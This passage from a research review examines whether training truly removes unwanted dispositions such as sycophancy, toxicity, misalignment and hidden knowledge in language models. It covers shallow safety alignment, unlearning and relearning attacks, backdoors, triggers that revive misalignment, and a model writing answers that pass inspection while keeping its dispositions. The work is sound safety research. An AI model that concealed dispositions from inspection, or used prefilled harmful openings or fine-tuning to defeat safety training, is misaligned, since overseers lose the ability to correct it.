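Filtering text offers little protection when a student model is trained to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers that preferred bears had bear-related words among their ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the untrained model did, even on text that never mentioned animals. Excluding 43 animal names from the comparison between teacher and student probabilities sharply reduced the transfer of the preference but didn't eliminate it.

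Askin and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on misalignment without writing any of the training text. When the student wrote the training answers and the misaligned teacher only scored each token, 67.2 percent of the student's test answers were misaligned, a higher share than after training on the teacher's own answers. So if a developer uses a copy of the misbehaving model to score its corrections, that copy may pass on its dispositions even when every answer looks clean.

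### The untested case of light edits

None of these experiments used lightly edited answers, and most of the traits were animal preferences or recently planted faults. The experiments show that removing visible signs of a trait isn't always enough, but they don't show that unedited words carry every disposition. A capable model might also deliberately write answers that pass inspection but preserve its dispositions.

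A direct test would start with two copies of a model, only one of them sycophantic. Researchers would collect answers from both and edit them until neither set contained visible flattery. They would then train a fresh copy of the sycophantic model on each set. If the copy trained on the sycophantic model's text stayed more sycophantic than the other, the unedited words would be the likely reason.

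Askin and colleagues' results suggest that an aligned teacher, where one exists, is a safer source of text. Training on such a teacher's answers brought narrowly misaligned models close to their original level of alignment, even though the prompts had nothing to do with safety. A developer who still has a version of the model from before the disposition appeared could use it to write the corrections. That wouldn't help with habits that go back to pretraining, such as the deference to users' claims that Yao and colleagues found in every base model they tested.

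## What changes inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can compare its next-token probabilities, or the activations that produce them, before and after training. They may find differences that behavioural tests miss. Most of this work concerns refusals and toxic language, and little of it involves training a model on its own text.

### Changes concentrated in the first few words

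Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and refusals tend to start the same way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96.1 percent of the answers Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat gave to 330 harmful requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then tested base models, which had no safety training, and began the base models' answers with only the opening words of a refusal. The table shows how often these models went on to write something harmful.

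| Opening words supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models could already finish a refusal, so safety training could succeed by teaching them only to start one.

Qi and colleagues measured how much training had changed chat models' predictions. They gave a chat model and its base model the same harmful request and the same first part of a harmful answer, then computed the KL divergence between their next-token predictions, repeating this at every position in the answer. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The chat models were public releases that had gone through their developers' own mixture of training, and the harmful answers came from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with its safeguards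 removed. The measurement therefore shows how the models continue text that the chat models would almost never write.

Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment. A simple product shows how it can look like a cure:

probability of a flattering answer = probability of a flattering opening × probability of continuing in the same way

Suppose training cuts the chance that the model opens with flattery from 99 to 1 percent but leaves the chance that it continues a flattering opening at 95 percent. The rate of flattering answers then falls from 94 to about 1 percent. But if the conversation already contains a flattering opening, perhaps because the user asks the model to finish an earlier answer, the model still continues it 95 percent of the time.

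This explained several known weaknesses. A safety-trained model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it, and a little further training can undo its refusals because only the first few tokens have to change.

Qi and colleagues suggest that SFT gives the model no practice at recovering from a harmful start because people write the examples, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts by helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, they suggest, the model gets no such practice once all the samples begin with a refusal, which is the problem PEARL addresses.

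The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, they placed up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, and they trained the model only on the refusal. To preserve its other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary requests with answers the same model had written earlier. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content 57.0 percent of the time, and the retrained model did so 4.5 percent of the time. On a general test of answer quality, the model's win rate against a reference model fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

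The retrained model also kept its refusals better after further fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo them. PEARL later applied the same idea to recoveries that the model samples itself.

### Why later words get little training

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and tried to explain it. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that lowers the average harmfulness of a model's own samples. Let h be the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given the tokens so far. The gradient is then a sum over positions, and position t contributes

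average of Cov( h(y₁…y_t), ∇ log π(y_t | earlier tokens) )

The covariance Cov is large if the choice of token y_t strongly affects how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. The same formula works for flattery. At the start of the pasta answer, "Great" might lead to flattery 95 percent of the time and "Actually" 5 percent, so training strongly affects that choice. After "Great point! You're right that", nearly every continuation flatters the user, so the covariance is close to zero and training hardly affects the choice of later words.

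The gradient is exactly zero only if the early tokens fully determine the score. If the model sometimes corrects itself halfway through and is rewarded for it, later tokens matter too. A real network also uses the same weights at every position, so training on the early tokens can also change later predictions.

Young shows that adding a penalty for failing to recover from bad beginnings restores the missing signal. At the optimum, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. If a model recovers 1 percent of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds raises this to 60 percent. The bad beginnings must come from a separate source because the model no longer produces them.

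*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation for SFT and DPO. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts most of the remaining words well, so they produce small gradients. The proof assumes that these predictions become almost certain. In two Llama base models, the probability of the correct next word rose after the first few positions but levelled off at around one half. At that level, the bound is too loose to guarantee smaller gradients, so the theorem is best read as describing a tendency.

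Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is only part of the problem. Models tend to continue whatever they have begun at any point in an answer, so training should teach them to recover throughout the answer, not just near its start.

The data also contribute. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the features distinguishing a preferred answer from a rejected one are often concentrated in the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO produce larger gradients for early tokens, partly because those tokens influence every later prediction.

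These findings suggest that an ordinary light edit also trains a model mainly up to the first correction. In the edited pasta answer, "Lengthen the cooking time" follows a sentence that already says the pasta cooks more slowly. The model would probably have written "Lengthen" there without training, so the edit teaches it little. To teach recovery, the editor would have to leave the mistake in place and correct it afterwards, as in "You're right that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains. No, that's backwards." This may not help. When He and colleagues appended a fixed sentence of this kind to bad beginnings, the model cheated slightly more often than after plain SFT.

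Other results limit the theory's scope. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a staged version by measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. Preference training can therefore suppress unsafe text well past the opening words, probably because the rejected answers include examples of that later text.

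*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the shallowness affects the model's output more than its ability to detect harmful text. The researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn into a partly written answer. The activations at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the distinction grew clearer the further the answer had gone. It was much less clear in the activations at the answer's own words. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore still have the information it needs to stop.

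### Toxic neurons that became less active

In the best-known study of what DPO changes inside a network, the components that had produced the bad behaviour were still there after training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language, such as insults and obscenities, in GPT-2 medium, a small and now very old model. Each layer of such a model contains a block of neurons. If x is the list of activations that reaches the block, its output is

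Σ σ(k_i · x) v_i

Neuron i compares x with its input weights k_i, and the function σ turns the match into an activation, which is close to zero when the match is poor. This activation scales the neuron's output weights v_i, which make some words more likely and others less likely.

Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's activations, then found the 128 neurons whose output weights aligned most closely with the classifier's direction. Several of them clearly promoted insults or obscenities. The researchers then built 24,576 preference pairs by having GPT-2 continue sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was what GPT-2 wrote while the classifier steered it towards toxicity.

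GPT-2 had written both halves of each training pair, so the data were close to on-policy. However, the good answer was natural and the bad one artificial, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement in light editing. DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. These prompts were very different from the Wikipedia sentences used in training, so the correction had spread well beyond the training contexts.

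DPO had hardly changed the weights of the toxic neurons. Every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted x, so that it matched the toxic neurons' input weights less well and activated them less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

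*MetaSteer* (2026) offers a simple reason why DPO might produce such a shift. For two possible next words, the difference in log-probability is

log π("lower") − log π("higher") = h · (e_lower − e_higher)

where h is the network's final list of activations and each e is the fixed list of output weights for a word. The fastest way to increase this difference is to move h in the direction of e_lower − e_higher. A constant shift in that direction makes "lower" more likely whether or not the model has worked out the physics, and leaves everything computed earlier in place. This is only an approximation for one pair of words. A model trained on many different corrections can't satisfy all of them with a single constant shift.

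In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the toxicity experiment on GPT-2 and three larger models. They seem to have reused GPT-2's pairs, which would mean the larger models weren't trained on their own outputs. To isolate the effect of the toxic neurons, they took each model before DPO and set only those neurons to their average activations after DPO. Even with the 256 most toxic neurons, this reproduced only 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16 percent in Mistral-7B and about 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

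The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others moved towards it, leaving a modest net reduction. Yang and colleagues reproduced most or all of DPO's effect by copying the shifts of all the neurons that had moved away from toxicity.

This revises the explanation but not the basic observation that the toxic neurons' weights barely changed. It also means that the size of a weight change is a poor measure of its effect. A developer who compared the weights before and after DPO would see almost no difference in any single neuron, even though average toxicity had fallen by about half.

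### Style features and middle layers

Neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as flattery or list formatting. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used such dictionaries in *The Anatomy of Alignment* to study what preference tuning rewards. They left two Gemma models unchanged and trained a small add-on that could only strengthen or weaken features at one layer. They trained it on pairs from the public UltraFeedback dataset using SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model. It is unclear whether the Gemma models had written the answers, so the result can't count as evidence about either on-policy or off-model data.

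The researchers used the features' descriptions to sort them into "alignment" features, such as honesty and safety, and "style" features, such as punctuation and layout. Then they switched off the add-on's control over one group at a time. A higher loss means the model fits the preference data less well.

| Features the add-on could not adjust | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
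| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The add-on relied much more on style than on honesty or safety. When the researchers trained a new add-on without access to the style features, the 2B model's score on a truthfulness test rose from 56.1 to 60.1 percent, and the 9B model's rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

Results from the add-on may exaggerate how much ordinary preference tuning depends on style, because the add-on badly damaged the models. The 9B model's score on school mathematics fell from 75.7 percent to zero, while a 9B model with ordinary SimPO training scored 77.8 percent. The add-on evidently met the training objective in a way that ordinary training didn't require. The sorting of features was also imprecise, because the automated classifier that did it agreed only moderately with human labels.

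Light edits should reduce this problem, because the two answers in a pair share most of their style. They don't eliminate it. If every correction deletes "Great point!", the model can identify the better answer by the missing compliment, without checking the facts. An editor could avoid this by keeping the compliment in some corrected answers and adding it to others where the user is right.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for the layers that carry the effect of post-training. Chaudhury compared the public base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, without training either further, on 80 preference pairs from a dataset of human judgments. The method was to copy activations from the tuned model into the base model, one layer at a time. Activations from the middle layers did most to make the base model favour the preferred answers, while those from early and late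 layers had little effect. In a regression over all 16 layers, only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient.

Chaudhury's experiment is weak evidence that preference training acts in one place in the model. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as a DPO model in one passage and as a product of supervised fine-tuning in another, so the experiment doesn't isolate preference tuning or show whether the training data were on-policy. The coefficient for layer 8 was also negative, so a larger difference between the two models at that layer was associated with a smaller effect.

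Copying a layer's activations also copies the effects of all earlier layers, so a peak in the middle doesn't show that training changed the weights there. The finding is compatible with Yang and colleagues' small, widespread shifts, which could add up to a single visible change partway through the network.

### The error signal behind sycophancy

For sycophancy, the closest study is *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (April 2026). It examined attention heads, which move information between tokens, in twelve open models. The heads most involved when a user stated a false belief overlapped by 40 to 87 percent, depending on the model, with those most involved when the model judged a false statement on its own. The paper describes these shared heads as a circuit common to sycophancy and lying.

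Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70 percent. The heads therefore carry a signal that something is wrong, which helps the model resist the user rather than making it agree. Sycophancy occurs when later processing overrides that signal.

The researchers then tested whether the circuit survives DPO against sycophancy. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 1,000 preference pairs made from trivia questions. The preferred answer corrected the user when the user was wrong and agreed when the user was right. The researchers constructed the answers and don't describe them as the models' own samples, so the training probably didn't use the models' own outputs. The sham control used the same prompts and pool of answers, but with random labels.

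Sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 percent in Mistral and from 52 to 28 percent in Gemma. The test set contained only 50 questions with a wrong opinion, so Mistral went from 14 sycophantic answers to 1.

To track the error signal, the researchers trained a probe (a simple classifier on the model's activations) to tell whether a user was wrong. They then tested it on true and false statements with no user involved. The table gives the probability that the probe rates a random false statement as more likely to be wrong than a random true one, so 0.5 is chance.

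| Model | Before training | After DPO against sycophancy | After sham DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

All the changes were within the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance. For Mistral, this is good evidence that the signal survived. Gemma's probe was weak to begin with, so its stability is less convincing evidence.

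The paper concludes that alignment training masks the circuit without removing it. The circuit does remain, but that doesn't show that sycophancy survived. An honest model also needs to detect the user's mistakes, so a model with no sycophancy left should give the same probe results.

The same objection applies to the paper's comparison of two versions of Llama 70B, 3.1 and 3.3, which share a base model but differ in post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39 percent in 3.1 to 3.5 percent in 3.3, but most of the shared heads remained. Deleting the activation direction linked to sycophancy raised the rate of agreement by 10.5 percentage points in 3.1 and by 27 points in 3.3.

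One interpretation is that the newer model still has a strong tendency to agree, which the error signal suppresses. Another is that post-training taught the model to use the error signal properly, so deleting the signal does more damage. A model that can't detect that a claim is false may agree with it even without a tendency to please the user. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and without details of Meta's training data it can't show what on-policy training would do.

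The same paper found that agreement on matters of opinion uses many of the same attention heads but a nearly unrelated direction in the activations. A correction that acts on the factual error signal may therefore have no effect on flattery about opinions.

### Does an intact component mean an intact disposition?

An intact component may not matter if nothing activates it. Suppose a toxic neuron is active only when its match with the incoming activations is above zero, and prompts that provoke insults gave a match of 2 before training. If training lowers the match by 3, those prompts give −1 and the neuron is inactive, but an unusual context that adds 2 would reactivate it. If training lowers the match by 10, perhaps no ordinary context could. The neuron's own weights are the same in both cases, so inspecting them can't show how safe the model is.

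A disposition here means a tendency to misbehave under certain conditions, so whether training has removed it depends on whether any such conditions remain. A developer should care about contexts that real users could create and changes that later training could plausibly cause. Multiplying seven neurons' input weights by ten fits neither category, so it shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that GPT-2 would do so in normal use. Such components may also have legitimate uses, since a model that moderates comments has to represent insults in some way.

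A small change can also last if later training is kept from undoing it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 percent. When they repeated the training with a strong constraint on how far predictions for the first five tokens could move, the rate reached only 4.6 percent. The shallow safety training survived because the later training couldn't easily change predictions for the few tokens it depended on. The constraint protects a model only while its developer controls all further training.

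Passing every output test doesn't show that a model has lost the disposition. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained language models that passed standard tests of safety and honesty but answered harmful requests and lied after a single update on harmless data. Outputs alone therefore can't rule out such a model, though the study doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one by accident.

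Four kinds of evidence would help to decide whether a surviving component still matters:

- Researchers could record its activations across many natural conversations, including long ones and ones on topics outside the training data. A component that often becomes active while the output stays polite is a warning, because some later step must be holding it back. Silence everywhere would be reassuring, though rare triggers could still escape the search.
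- They could delete the component from the repaired model and see whether the bad behaviour then returns more slowly under further training. If deletion makes no more difference than deleting random components of similar strength, the component was probably just a leftover.
- They could apply the same intervention to a model that never had the disposition. If strengthening similar neurons makes that model equally toxic, the return of toxicity in the repaired model isn't evidence that an old disposition survived.
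- For sycophancy, they could measure the step that overrides the error signal. They would keep the signal fixed and vary only how strongly the user believes the false claim, in the original model, the repaired model and a model trained on random labels. If the user's confidence no longer affected the answer even indirectly, through later layers, that would be much better evidence of removal than the survival of the error signal is of suppression.

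The most useful comparison for training on lightly edited outputs would run these tests on two copies of a model with the same rate of sycophancy after training, one trained on edits to its own answers and the other on another model's corrections. On-policy training tends to keep a model close to its starting point, so we might expect it to leave more of the old mechanism in place. Lee and colleagues' nearly on-policy experiment fits this expectation, but Yang and colleagues found equally small weight changes when they trained other models on pairs probably written by GPT-2. The DPO objective, which penalises movement away from the reference model, may therefore explain the small changes just as well as the source of the text does.

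## Attempts to bring removed behaviour back

Another way to test whether a disposition has survived is to train the repaired model further and see whether the behaviour returns. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as facts useful for building biological weapons, while keeping its other abilities. One common method raises the model's loss on text it should forget and lowers it on text it should keep. Another, called RMU, pushes the model's activations in a random direction whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

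### Relearning some facts to recover others

The simplest test is to retrain the model on the forgotten facts and see how fast its accuracy recovers. But this retraining also teaches the facts again, so a quick recovery doesn't prove that the model had kept them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem with a test that runs as follows:

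1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, 628 questions in their experiments.
4. Test it on the other 157 questions.

If the model can now answer questions whose answers weren't in the retraining data, those answers must have been in its weights before retraining.

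Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then retrained each unlearned model and tested it on questions left out of the retraining. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing its accuracy on those questions by that of the original model after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge.

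The recovery rate includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge the models had kept, though they had still kept most of it. If the original model scored 60 percent on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 53 percent. Guessing alone would score 25 percent, so the model would have recovered about 79 percent of the original model's margin over guessing.

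The results differed for facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were the birth years of invented people. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35 percent for the other two methods, so those models answered fewer than 35 percent of the untouched questions correctly. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2 percent after the same retraining. By this test, the two methods had removed nearly all of the added facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. If the same is true of dispositions, it supports the worry that planted misbehaviour is unusually easy to remove.

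The researchers also checked that the test could detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the weights that had learned the facts couldn't change. Accuracy on the forgotten facts fell to 35 percent, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83 percent on the others. Even if retraining failed to recover the other facts, that would not prove they had been removed, because unlearning could have hidden each fact in a different part of the network, and retraining on some might then not uncover the rest.

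### Stronger attacks and better controls

Later studies found the same weakness in many more methods. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports successful attacks on every unlearning method it tested, with fine-tuning among the most effective. Fine-tuning can work with very little data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU. Training it on five examples of material it was supposed to keep raised its score on hazardous biology questions from 29.9 to 62.4 percent, close to the 64.4 percent it scored before unlearning.

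Feng and colleagues nevertheless doubt that such tests always measure surviving knowledge. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. The questions were written after the model's release, so its training data couldn't have contained the answers. Yet its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, which suggests that patterns in the questions helped it choose the right answers. The same improvement in an unlearned model would have looked like recovered knowledge.

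Prompts can also supply answers. One attack searches for a 100-token string that, when placed before each question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues estimate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, and that encoding enough answers to reach the reported accuracy would take about 1,430. They optimised a string on an overfitted copy of a small Llama model, and it raised the original model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

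Measured recovery also depends on the answer format. After retraining, unlearned models regained their original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, some models recovered much less. A test for the return of sycophancy should therefore not rely only on multiple-choice questions.

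These objections apply less strongly to Deeb and Roger's result than to most others. Their recovery rate compares two models that had the same retraining, so learning the question format should help both. They also ran the necessary control for the invented birth years, but not for facts from pretraining, because that would have required training another Llama model without those facts.

Newer unlearning methods resist relearning better, but not completely. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's split between retraining and test facts. It finds that ordinary methods mostly change the dominant components of the model's internal representations, which retraining easily reverses. Its own method also changes minor components, and those changes mostly survive retraining. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a new method slowed relearning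 more than older ones did but still fell short of a model retrained without the data. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored best of eight at forgetting in one comparison, but its forgetting also weakened when the researchers fine-tuned on the forgotten material. Because that fine-tuning re-teaches the facts, the test gives little evidence of how much of the recovery came from surviving knowledge.

### Copying a suppressed model into new weights

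Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether perfect outputs are enough. They trained a small, 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on only the English. The English-only model was their ideal because it had never learned Korean, which they wanted to remove from the first model.

They then trained the bilingual model to match the ideal model's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the same probabilities. All three models now behaved almost identically. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. An experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication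 and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

A toy network with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose its tendency to produce some unwanted output is their product:

f = u · v

In the old model, u = 1 and v = 10, so f = 10. Training that penalises the output can simply reduce u to zero. Now f = 0, the error is zero and so is the gradient, so further training on the same target leaves v at 10. A new model might start with u = v = 0.1, which gives f = 0.01. The two models behave almost identically, but a small training step of size η towards the unwanted output raises f by about

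η(u² + v²)

The old model initially learns the behaviour at a speed of 100η and the new one at 0.02η, a 5,000-fold difference. The old model is faster because its v is large, which no test of its current outputs would reveal. Similarly, preference training left the weights of GPT-2's toxic neurons intact but reduced the input that activates them.

Training a model on its own edited text also starts from the old weights. Lee and colleagues trained their model to match the full probabilities of an ideal model, whereas an edited dataset gives less guidance because it supplies only sampled text with corrections. If their stronger method left Korean easy to relearn, light edits are unlikely to erase stored knowledge. A new model starts without that knowledge and learns only what the teacher's outputs convey.

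No ideal teacher is available in practice, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted skill with ordinary unlearning methods, then trained a new model on the suppressed model's output probabilities. The new models resisted relearning much better than the suppressed ones, and some came close to a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The results depended on the teacher's quality. In arithmetic, copying a model suppressed with RMU, which had 62 percent accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8 percent on the unwanted ones, helped less than copying a teacher with 80 and 1.3 percent.

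Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them. They mixed the suppressed weights θ with random noise N,

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

and trained the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model. Here α sets how much of the old network to replace and β sets the size of the noise. Increasing α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data for 60 to 80 percent of the computing cost. It was less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model. There it slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but reduced general knowledge scores by almost 5 percent, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they trained the damaged copy too little.

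For a developer who wants to remove a disposition, the closest equivalent would be to edit the model's answers and train a different model on them, as Bai and colleagues did. But they used a pretrained model, which may already have the disposition. Training on a teacher model's outputs also transfers whatever behaviour the teacher still shows, and training to match its output probabilities can transfer even a backdoor, as Mansurov and colleagues found.

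### Is a disposition like a stored fact?

To answer 157 questions about the birth years of invented people, a model must have stored the right year for each person, because it can't work out one person's year from the others'. A disposition, by contrast, may only be a preference among answers that the model can already write. A model that corrects its users can still write flattery, because it was trained on a great deal of it.

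In that case, a disposition should be easier to overwrite than a fact. Raising the probability of honest answers from 1 to 99 percent means moving their log-odds by about 9.2, and an example on almost any topic could push in the right direction. Several results fit this expectation:

- In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), about 35 training steps on secure code were enough to realign a broadly misaligned model by the main measure. Some other measures took much longer to recover.
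- Askin and colleagues misaligned Qwen2.5-14B in 12 different ways and tried to repair it with 12 sets of aligned data. Most of the repair sets left little misalignment, whether or not they resembled the data that had caused it. Llama and OLMo models gave similar results.
- He and colleagues tried an unlearning method on their broadly misaligned model, training it against the insecure code that had caused the problem. This cut misaligned answers from 29.5 to 4.3 percent, about as well as SFT on safety answers. He and colleagues found that after 18,000 new examples of insecure code, the rate was back up to 14.1 percent.

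The same flexibility would make a disposition easier to teach again. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that researchers could misalign and realign models repeatedly once they had evened out the lengths of the answers. Before that, a small number of aligned examples had seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but most of that effect came from differences in answer length. The models may be switching between preferences without losing the ability to follow either one.

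When retraining brings a removed behaviour back, this is weaker evidence that the original survived if the behaviour is a disposition than if it is recall of a fact. Deeb and Roger's models recalled facts that were absent from the retraining, so the retraining couldn't have taught those facts. But suppose a developer removes a model's flattery, then retrains it on flattering answers about cooking. If it then flatters users about their business plans, the retraining may have taught a general habit from scratch. Testing on different topics from the retraining doesn't rule this out, because dispositions generalise across topics.

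Some dispositions include stored information, so their return is stronger evidence that they were never fully removed. A backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, like the one that returned after pirate training, requires the model to store both the exact trigger and the response to it. Sycophancy doesn't require such information, so it is probably closer to a pure preference. Even so, retraining can leave internal traces of a disposition. In *Persona Features*, training a misaligned model on correct health answers made a "toxic persona" feature less active but didn't return it to its original level.

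### Conditional misalignment

A change of context can also bring a behaviour back without more training. In *Conditional misalignment*, published in April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for the broad misalignment that narrow harmful training can cause. The first mixes harmless examples into the harmful data, and the second trains the model on harmless examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad answers seem expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The researchers hoped that the model would then behave badly only when given the instruction.

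All three remedies seemed to work on ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. The table shows what happened when the researchers added something that resembled the harmful training.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned on ordinary questions | Added context | Misaligned in that context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% harmless answers mixed with insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | Answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
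| 80% safe recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | User is bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| 10,000 harmless answers after insecure code | GPT-4o | Near 0% | Answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
| Requests that present insecure code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | Materials for a class | 7.1% |

The fishing figure is for a single question, and the others are averages over eight. The contexts weren't harmful on their own. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when asked for a Python string, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost none with the classroom wording. The method in the last row is similar to inoculation prompting but milder, and it uses varied requests instead of one fixed instruction.

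Inoculation prompting itself produced some strange triggers. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction also gave misaligned answers when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a hidden Hitler persona, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, most of the models almost never gave Hitler as their name. With the inoculation prompt, they nearly always did, compared with 31 percent for models trained without it. Even telling them never to adopt unexpected characters, a trigger that a developer could hardly have guessed, brought the persona back in many cases.

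Training on harmless answers afterwards is the closest of the three to training on edited outputs, because only it tries to repair an already misaligned model. It also left by far the least misalignment, at 0.41 percent, or about ten of 2,400 answers (100 answers to each of eight questions in each of three training runs). Earlier work on GPT-4o found misalignment rates of up to 65 percent in coding contexts after training on insecure code alone. The repair therefore seems to have removed nearly all the misalignment in the triggering context as well, although the tests weren't identical. The remaining cases came from two of the eight questions. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and in DeepSeek it persisted after about 43,000 harmless examples.

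This is limited evidence about light edits. The misaligned models trained on harmless answers written by the original GPT-4.1, not on their own text, and nobody had edited those answers to correct a fault. The prompts were ordinary requests for help, so the models got little practice at behaving well in the contexts that later triggered misalignment. A developer who sampled and corrected answers in coding contexts could probably do better, but would first need to know that those contexts triggered misalignment.

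In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on its own filtered answers, but to install a fault rather than repair one. They instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, kept the answers that were confidently wrong, and fine-tuned the same model on them with the instruction included. To make sure the data would change the model, they discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a". When they later gave the model the same instruction with ordinary questions, 11.6 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B.

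GPT-4.1's own text thus caused about half as much unintended misalignment. Training on a model's own text also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. In another comparison, misalignment was greater when the model found the training text less probable. This fits the mathematics of self-generated data, in which familiar text changes a model less. By the same reasoning, a model's own text may be less effective at undoing a fault.

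### The comparison a good test needs

A retraining test needs a control model that never had the disposition. The control should go through the same repair training and then the same retraining as the repaired model. The control in He and colleagues' test on broad misalignment did not get the repair training. The test should compare how many examples each model needs before the behaviour reaches a chosen rate. Both models should also start from similar rates, since a model that still flatters 6 percent of the time is already closer to the chosen rate than one that flatters 1 percent of the time.

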